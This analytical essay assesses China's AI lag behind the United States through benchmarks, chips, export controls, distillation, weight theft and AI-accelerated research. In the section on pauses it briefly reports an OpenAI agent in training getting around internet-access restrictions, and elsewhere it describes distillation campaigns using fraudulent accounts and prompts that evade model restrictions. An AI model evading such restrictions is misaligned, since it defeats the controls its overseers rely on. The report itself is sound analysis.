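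The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones can differ from China's lag behind the United States. In July 2023 the best-known open model was American. That model, Meta's Llama 2-70B, scores 113 on Epoch AI's index, while China's Baichuan1-7B, from the month before, scores 90. Open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, while Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months over roughly the same period. Part of that difference comes from Epoch AI's two ways of deciding when one model has caught up with another. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are now open, so the two lags should be close. They would differ again if a Chinese company kept its best model closed, which would make the open-weight lag overstate China's, or if an American company released the best open model, which would make the open-weight lag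 understate China's.

All of these comparisons leave out models that outsiders can't test. Edwards and Emberson note that leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and their data include one unreleased system from Google DeepMind, an "AI co-mathematician", without an index score. What matters is how long each side waits:

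true lag = measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

If the measured lag is seven months, but American companies finish a model four months before releasing it and Chinese companies one month before, the true lag is ten months. If those delays are reversed, it is four months. Chinese companies that publish their models to win users have an incentive to do so quickly. This incentive suggests that the American delay is probably longer, and that the published figures are more likely to understate China's lag than to overstate it. Benchmarks cannot rule out a secret Chinese model, since a military laboratory would have no reason to enter one in a public ranking.

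On broad tests that include unseen questions, the best Chinese models were about six to eight months behind in the spring and early summer of 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 suggests that the gap has not changed much since. Estimates of a few weeks are based mostly on public tests, rankings or percentages. The lag can be shorter on particular skills, as it was for GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks.

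### What a lag leaves open

In mid-2026 the AI company Doubleword drew a straight line through the falling lag of open models on one benchmark and found that the line would reach zero around 3 December. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) was partly a joke, and Doubleword went on to repeat the exercise on 18 benchmarks because one could not give the whole picture. Six days before the predicted date, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

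Other measurements differ even on whether the gap is shrinking or growing. AISI saw the lag on cyber tasks shrink between 2025 and the summer of 2026, and Lea's percentages fell all year. Edwards and Emberson found a slight increase, from three months to four. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the gap may be widening, because American companies use AI to speed up the development of their next models. AISI refuses to extrapolate its result, because GLM-5.2 had matched American models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and nobody knew how long Chinese developers would need to repeat them.

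The gap in capability can grow even if the lag in time stays the same. When the frontier advances 14 points a year, a seven-month lag equals about 8 points. If the frontier accelerated to 30 points a year and China stayed seven months behind, the gap would grow to 17.5 points. A constant lag is therefore less reassuring for China if AI is expected to speed up its own development.

The lag also does not translate into a gap in military strength. In its 2026 report *Red Lines*, the Center for a New American Security puts China three to twelve months behind but judges that leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. According to Huxiu's summary of the Chinese translation, power consumption and slow responses have so far kept the models from wide use. Six more months of progress on benchmarks would not by itself remove either obstacle.

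A model that is well behind can also do damage. Kimi K3 completed the entire 32-step attack in one of its ten attempts, and the best American models did so in six or seven. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 65% of the time. The simulated company had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the two institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

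## Projecting chips, power, money and talent

Even a lag of six to eight months will shrink only if China advances faster than the United States. Anyone who predicts that China will take the lead therefore has to say what will grow faster in China, and by how much.

### How long catching up takes

Suppose the leader has R times as much of some input as the follower. Each year the leader multiplies its amount by a, and the follower multiplies its own by b. After t years the leader has R × aᵗ and the follower has bᵗ, measured in units of the follower's starting amount. Setting the two equal gives

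years to parity = ln R / (ln b − ln a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If b is no larger than a, the follower never catches up.

In an invented example, a follower has an eighth of the leader's computing power and quadruples it every year, while the leader triples its own. The follower catches up in about seven years (ln 8 ≈ 2.08, divided by ln 4 − ln 3 ≈ 0.29). If the follower's computing power grew by a factor of only 3.2 a year, catching up would take about 32 years. Halving the starting gap makes less difference, shortening seven years to five. The growth rates matter more than the size of today's gap and are harder to know, though people argue a good deal about the gap.

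### Who owns the world's AI chips

Analysts usually count different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip) that could do the same arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world total at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned over 70%. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. The Chinese share had been falling, so the formula gives no date for parity when applied to that trend.

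This count omits smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. These estimates still exclude computing power rented abroad, because Epoch AI includes only chips physically moved into China.

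A newer Epoch AI count uses customs records to work out where chips end up, regardless of who owns them. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave shares of 75% and 15% for the supercomputers in its dataset. China's true shares may be higher, since the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for China as lower bounds because the country is secretive about its computing infrastructure.

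By these counts, the American advantage is between fivefold and fourteenfold. At the invented growth rates above, a fivefold gap would close in about six years and a fourteenfold gap in only about nine.

Chinese models are closer to American ones than these ratios suggest. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a sevenfold deficit is about two years of growth, yet the best Chinese models trail by well under a year. Chan, the China specialist at Brookings, says this is probably due to a mix of more efficient models, smuggling, overseas computing, distillation and other factors. The American total is also divided among rival companies, which use much of it to serve customers. China could therefore catch up in models while still well behind in chips.

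### A count that puts China first

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, cite a white paper that reverses the ranking. In it, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, puts China's share of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity at about 39% and the US share at 31%. Qian and Liu do not say which machines the academy counted. They also report 5,381 data centres in the United States and about 449 in China.

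How countries rank in computing power depends on the length of the numbers used to count operations. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Huawei's Ascend 950, for example, is twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts 16-bit operations, whereas *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a Chinese national target of 300 billion billion 32-bit operations a second in 2025. A 32-bit count favours a country with many older or general-purpose machines, because specialised AI chips perform best on short numbers.

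Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate that China has about 11% of the world total measured in gigawatts. That is twice its share measured in computing power, presumably because Chinese companies own less efficient chips. The forecast assumes that China's share in gigawatts will reach 15% by 2031, which means growing about 6% a year faster than the world for five years. At that pace, China would need about 30 years to close a sevenfold gap with the United States if the United States grew at the world's rate.

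None of these alternatives puts China ahead, so the academy must have counted a different set of machines. Its figure might be a fair measure of total capacity for everyday AI. But the independent counts of AI chips are more useful for forecasting who will build the best models, because their definitions are known and they cover the hardware that developers train on.

Qian and Liu also simulate the two economies and find that China might converge with the United States or partly surpass it. Some of that convergence comes from their assumption that AI matures faster in China, with a growth parameter of 0.38 against 0.30 for the United States. They base the Chinese number on the spread of internet access between 2001 and 2011, and set the American one lower because fewer American organisations use generative AI.

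### What China can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Nvidia's chips are much faster, and Huawei's Ascend 950 does only about half the arithmetic of an Nvidia H100. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's expected output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total.

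China's output also includes chips from Huawei's competitor Cambricon, which plans to deliver 500,000 this year, according to Chan. Even if each one equalled an H100, Nvidia would still outproduce Huawei and Cambricon together by about 17 to 1. Nvidia's total excludes Google's chips, of which Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in the entire year.

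Huawei's tightest current limit is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory, so they do fewer kinds of work well. The other 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smugglers, and the stockpile should run out this year.

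The same model can show Huawei catching up with Nvidia or falling further behind, depending on which memory is counted. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory in both years, its deficit would shrink from about 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold in 2028. At that pace, parity would come about 13 years after 2028, by the formula. But Huawei also uses foreign and slower memory, and with these included, its actual deficit this year is only 26-fold. If it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone by 2028, that deficit would roughly quadruple.

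Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese memory production expands enormously and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, about a seventh of what Nvidia might make in 2028. Huawei's output would have to nearly quadruple in each of the two years before. If Huawei then kept up that pace, and Nvidia's output doubled every year from 2028, the two companies would produce equal amounts around 2035. China would need a little longer to own as many chips as the Americans, who would already have built up a stock.

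In September, Huawei moved the launch of its next flagship chip from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. An earlier launch does not relieve the shortage, however. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the better version of the Ascend 950 in Inner Mongolia, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

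Sources disagree about the factories' planned output. Chan describes a goal of raising advanced production from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year. A wafer is the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes a fivefold increase to 100,000 a month. Both accounts describe the same rate of growth, but the second target is twelve times as large as the first.

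### What China can buy, rent or smuggle

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and for a time it applied a "presumption of denial", meaning exporters could expect a refusal. A January 2026 rule replaced this with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chip. The rule limited shipments to China to half of what American customers received.

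Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional records described in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Approval does not guarantee delivery. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, Beijing also restricts imports of the H200 to push its companies towards Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for the year.

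Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. A day earlier, the US administration had moved to limit sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

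Congress may tighten the rules further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed at the start of December to add three bills to the annual defence package, though none was law yet. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over changes to export rules, the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their processors are, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment and servicing it.

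Anyone projecting China's supply of chips therefore has to guess what two governments will decide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

### Whether the controls slow China down

Supporters of the controls can cite the shortage itself. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips and order them when they can. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, but the training failed even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Chinese chip software is bug-prone and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

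Critics say the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they had lacked. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. Chan reports that domestic makers had 41% by 2025. He expects the controls to slow China in the near term but thinks they may speed up its chip industry over the medium and long term.

A rising market share is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese makers' share would reach 100% if Nvidia left the market, even if they made no extra chips. China set out to become a leader in every major segment of the chip industry in 2014, long before the controls on AI chips, although Chan argues that American restrictions gave the effort its urgency.

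The controls may also have changed what Chinese developers work on. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) studies forks, which are copies of a software project that programmers make to develop it themselves. Around major American policy announcements, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among those associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power. Jin and colleagues call this an association, and DeepSeek and others were releasing popular open models in the same years, which would have attracted Chinese programmers anyway.

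Separating controls on chips from controls on the machines that make them resolves much of the dispute. Denying China chips creates demand for Chinese substitutes, but the machine controls limit how many it can produce and how good they are. For a forecast to 2028, it seems safe to assume that the two together slow China down, because Chinese production replaces only a small part of what Nvidia could sell. By 2035, the extra effort that the controls provoked might have paid off, but nobody has a good way to estimate that yet.

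### Electricity, money and researchers

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but it has not yet built larger AI data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts for computing equipment and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By early 2028 Horinger should have about twice its current power but only 1.7 times its current computing capacity.

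The gap in money is at least as wide as the gap in chips. Chan told Congress in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's biggest investors in AI, plans to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. Chinese companies can't make up the difference from sales, since the country's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

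China also gets less computing power for its money. If the better Ascend 950 costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a dollar spent on it buys less than a third of the computing power it would buy if spent on Nvidia's B300. For work limited by memory speed, as running a model often is, the two chips may be equally good value.

Of the inputs, China comes closest to the United States in researchers. Chan reports that up to half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. That number is old, and a count of Chinese researchers can include people who work in California. According to Qian and Liu, 50 of the 100 most-cited AI papers came from the United States and 34 from China. The formula is of little use for talent, because a researcher who moves from Beijing to San Francisco changes both countries' totals.

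### The best case for China closing the gap

American companies may run short of electricity just as China solves its chip problem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading machine of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. In the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one contributor gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking after 2030 because of the power shortage, if it can build its own advanced chipmaking machines. The reply is that spare power only helps a country that has enough chips to use it, and less efficient chips use up some of the surplus.

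China's manufacturers can compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Huawei plans to sell systems this year that link up to 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia's fastest network joins 72. Epoch AI warns that the numbers aren't directly comparable. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with every other at full speed, but in Huawei's system messages between distant chips go through shared links that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to determine how well its system works.

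State direction could help China's chipmakers improve. If Beijing steers developers towards Huawei, the company can learn from their complaints what to fix, which is how Nvidia built much of its software advantage. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek now runs its V4 model on Huawei's chips, which is progress since the failure with R2. But running a finished model is easier than training one, and the leading Chinese laboratories still rely largely on Nvidia for training. Steering them away from better chips slows them down in the meantime.

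Talent may be China's greatest advantage, since good researchers can find methods that need fewer chips. But American laboratories can read published Chinese papers and use the same methods on more hardware.

### The best case against it

China's disadvantages in chips multiply one another. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, to fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as China's SMIC through 2030. Nvidia also plans to stack two layers of circuits from 2028, two years before Huawei does, which would raise the advantage to nearly fourfold. Nvidia's bigger packages would then hold more of these denser chips. One counterargument is that Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips, and that China could concentrate the chips it has on one project.

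The American advantage in capital looks overwhelming, but it depends on investors who expect a return. If they lost patience, American growth could fall quickly. In the invented example, cutting the leader's yearly growth from threefold to twofold shortens the time to parity from seven years to three. A slump in AI investment would probably reach China too, though state money might soften it there.

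Chipmaking tools are the hardest obstacle to get around. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print patterns with light of very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it isn't allowed to sell them to China. SMIC uses older machines that have to print each layer in several passes, which ruins more chips and costs more. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines to make a difference until after 2030. Someone who forecasts that China will lead in computing power by 2028 therefore has to explain where it will get the chips without machines of this kind, though someone forecasting for 2038 could reasonably cite the prototype as part of the explanation.

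## How a follower could jump ahead and how a leader could pull away

Projections of chips and money assume that present trends continue, but several things could change them. China could copy American models by training on their answers, steal the models or the methods behind them, or discover techniques that need far fewer chips. American companies could also pause development. Any of these that would stop helping China once the two countries were level can explain catching up but not overtaking. America could also pull further ahead than the trends suggest if AI begins to speed up AI research.

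### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible answer. A paid account doesn't give a rival the information needed to do this. Developers instead collect a stronger model's answers and train their own model to predict them, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3.

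In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training material for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't check this.

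The US government then made accusations of its own. In July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 while developing Kimi K3, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

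The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. A mistake in this list doesn't refute the rest of the advisory, but it is a reason not to treat every detail as established.

Beijing denies the accusations. In July, China's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) said that they lacked "any actual evidence" and reflected a double standard, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. The charge of a double standard has some support. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data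 for its model Inkling. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train models. This doesn't show that the Chinese companies are innocent, because Anthropic accepts distillation itself as a normal method and its complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service.

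The ministry also argues that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to be copies. Kimi K3 came out about a month after Claude Fable 5, which leaves little time to build a model of 2.8 trillion parameters around Fable's answers. But adding some of those answers late in training would be enough, and MiniMax's switch within a day suggests how quickly a company can start collecting answers.

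The public evidence on whether Kimi K3 was distilled from Claude is mixed. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the model identified itself as Claude in a significant share of the answers he analysed. Distillation would explain this, but so might training on the many Claude conversations posted online. Moonshot's head of business, Huang Zhenxin, denied that the model came from distillation and credited its performance to three techniques the company developed itself, according to UDN's Taiwanese report *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*. Before the September advisory, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers thought the American claims lacked evidence.

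Even if every accusation is true, it is unclear how much distillation helped. Interconnects estimates that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is enough to matter in the refinement that follows a model's main training, a stage for which Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens of example answers. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only 1.5 to 4 billion, and Interconnects considers their effect negligible. The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central, but the size of a campaign doesn't show how much it improved the model. Chan told Congress that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent" and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress.

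A large part of that limit comes from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts problems and learns from which attempts succeed. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so the developer needs chips to generate them and can't substitute another model's answers. Training on copied answers can also make a model worse, for reasons that researchers often can't predict.

American officials mostly describe distillation as a way to catch up. Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, warned that it threatens "to close the gap", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). In September, Bessent went further and said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*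 (2026).

A model trained by distillation can surpass the model it learned from. Interconnects points out that Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it. A Chinese developer could also combine the best abilities of several American models, which the September advisory says these companies try to do, and then improve the result with its own research. That research is what would put it ahead, because a model that already matches the models it was distilled from has much less to learn from their answers.

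If American companies managed to stop distillation, China's lag would probably grow for a while. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories more than big technology companies, which have other sources of data. Stopping distillation would be difficult. Lawfare describes a market of intermediaries that resell access to Claude at 70 to 90% below the official price. Their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as distillers, so a company would have to pick out the distillers' requests from everyone else's.

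### Stealing the model itself

A finished model is a file of parameters, also called weights. Someone who copied the file would have the whole model at once, and could run it without paying the developer or having to get past its safeguards. Theft could also close the gap faster than distillation, because a thief need not wait for a release and might take a model still in testing that is ahead of everything on public sale.

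Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies can't currently prevent a determined state from stealing their models. They cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put the companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much more than a few months of quick fixes.

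This establishes that theft is possible, not that China has done it. The accusations by Anthropic and the three agencies are about questions sent to models, not copied weights. Press reports can blur the difference. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) says an April memo by Kratsios said that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) says the same memo was about proxy accounts and prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Someone who read only the first report could easily think the White House had announced a theft of weights.

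A stolen model would bring China level with the United States on the day of the theft. To stay level, China would have to improve the model as fast as the Americans improved theirs, or steal again. It would also need the chips to run the model. Stolen methods could be more useful in the long run, because Chinese researchers could combine them with ideas that American companies don't have. Rosen (2026) reports in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* that Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told Congress that Chinese actors steal trade secrets as well as distilling models. If secrets flow only one way, China could end up knowing more than the United States and could then overtake it, though a country with a fraction of the chips would still have trouble using everything it knew.

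### Doing more with fewer chips

A new technique could help China most if it made American chips matter less. Fortune reports that Yutong Zhang, the president of Moonshot, said her company couldn't simply add computing power and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. Chinese developers have adopted or invented several methods that reduce the computing power or memory a model needs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so a very large model costs less to run. DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces the computation needed to relate each token to earlier ones. Quantisation stores numbers less precisely, for example in four bits instead of sixteen, which saves memory but may reduce quality.

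DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency rests largely on the $5.6 million training cost it reported for V3. NSA, CISA and FBI call this figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. Just Security argues that the efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. But the techniques are real, and other developers use them. Chan notes that Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, and that American researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese papers.

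A technique that is easy to adopt is of limited use for overtaking, because the leader can adopt it too. Suppose the leader has seven times as many chips, and the follower discovers a method that doubles what each chip can do. The follower's disadvantage falls from sevenfold to three-and-a-half-fold. When the leader adopts the method, the disadvantage returns to sevenfold, though both countries have better models. To pass the leader on computing power alone, the follower would need a method more than seven times as efficient, and would need to keep it secret long enough to train a model with it.

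Secrecy would be a big change for Chinese companies, which tend to publish. Huang says that Moonshot makes its core techniques and papers public, even a new training algorithm that he claims halves the cost of reaching a given performance. A company that had found a sevenfold improvement might keep it secret. A method could also be hard to copy because it depended on unusual data or on equipment that only China had.

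So far, Chinese laboratories have caught up through breakthroughs and then fallen behind again. Rosen reports that Stanford researchers found DeepSeek's R1 matched the most advanced American AI in February 2025. Fourteen months later, CAISI found DeepSeek's next major model eight months behind. When Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that even if American laboratories pulled ahead again, China had shown that it could close the gap quickly. But Moonshot conceded when it announced the model that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were noticeably better to use, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

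### When the leader pauses

A pause by the leader could let the follower overtake without speeding up. If every leading American developer stopped improving its models and China continued at its usual pace, a seven-month lag would disappear in seven months, after which China would lead. A two-week pause would reduce the lag by two weeks.

The pauses of 2026 were mostly short or partial. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, after an agent in training had got around restrictions on internet access. The company said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

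A pause at one company doesn't stop a country's progress, because the country's lead depends on its best model, whichever company made it. If two American companies paused at different times, the United States might not lose any of its lead. The effect of a pause may also take months to appear, since companies already have finished models waiting for release.

A long pause might also slow China. Developers who rely on distilling new American models would have nothing better to copy, so they would catch up with the last release and then have to advance through their own research. No one knows how fast they could do that, because they have always had a better model to learn from. Anyone who says that a pause would give China the lead should therefore say how long it would last, how many companies it would cover and how fast China would move without a leader to follow.

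### AI that speeds up AI research

The United States could pull away if its models took over much of the work of developing better ones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) calls the extreme version recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems modify their own algorithms and rapidly become more capable. But a much smaller speed-up would also change the size of a lead.

Suppose an American company is four months ahead of a Chinese competitor when its AI starts making its research run five times faster. During the four months the competitor needs to reach the same point, the American company makes as much progress as it would normally make in 20 months. The gap in ability is then five times as large, assuming that the competitor gains no similar speed-up in those four months and that none of the American company's advances leak.

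The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time. It measures progress in months at the ordinary pace and gives the position four months after the American speed-up begins.

| Assumption | American progress | Chinese deficit |
|---|---|---|
| China continues at the ordinary pace | 20 | 20 |
| China doubles its pace from the start | 20 | 16 |
| China steals the current model after two months, but not the speed-up | 20 | 8 |
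| China steals it after two months and gains the full speed-up | 20 | 0 |
| American research runs only twice as fast | 8 | 8 |

If China gains the same fivefold speed-up on reaching the American starting point, the deficit stops growing at 20 months, but if it never gains one, the deficit keeps growing by four months every month. A theft or a pause by the leader therefore becomes more valuable to the follower as the leader accelerates. A leader working at five times the ordinary pace loses ten weeks of ordinary progress if it pauses for two weeks.

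A follower may gain some of the leader's speed-up without theft. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its own software development. If American companies sell the tools that accelerate research, Chinese developers can use them through intermediaries. The companies could keep their best research models to themselves, but they would lose sales.

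Current evidence does not show anything like a fivefold speed-up. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models as raters. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

These two findings are compatible. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the work as a whole goes 1/(1 − f + f/s) times as fast. If the work Claude leads would otherwise take 26% of the time, and Claude finished it instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take people as long as before. Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, so the real speed-up could be greater. To make research five times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 80% of the work.

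The remaining work may be the hardest to accelerate. AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may still occupy thousands of chips for a week. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. They also give the counterargument that progress could become self-reinforcing, even without more chips, if each model finds more efficient algorithms for training the next. That depends on the improvements not shrinking too quickly at each step, and nobody knows yet whether they will.

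The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a good reason to keep watching. A current forecast should include some chance that the leader accelerates sharply before the follower can, but the index alone doesn't show that this has begun.

### Whether arriving first would be decisive

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". His argument assumes that a large lead in AI would become a military one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the reasoning behind this kind of claim. AGI could automate most or all labour, and large numbers of AI systems working together could massively speed up economic growth and technological progress. A country with that advantage would also gain military superiority. If AI speeds up its own development, even a short lead could grow into one that a rival can't recover from.

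The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy at West Point, describes how a superintelligence might give a country such superiority. It could produce a "wonder weapon" that gets past cyber defences, disables an enemy's command systems and outperforms anything the enemy has. It might also expand industry so much that the distribution of power changes without a war.

One objection is that a rival could copy the leader quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a country with very advanced AI might dominate one with today's AI, but doubt that it could dominate a country only slightly behind. In their example, a country at capability level 30 might have a decisive advantage over one at level 15 but not over one at level 29. If a rival can distil or steal the leading model, the leader may never get far enough ahead. The 20-month lead in the example above might be enough, but keeping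 it would require much better security than AI companies have now. A rival that couldn't copy the leader might instead sabotage its data centres or attack them with missiles.

Armed forces also take time to adopt new technology. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI could bring strategic surprise only if its applications were integrated into military capabilities. Military strength depends heavily on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Believers in a decisive advantage can answer that a cyberattack doesn't need large numbers of weapons or robots. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring some military advantages but is uncertain exactly what they would be.

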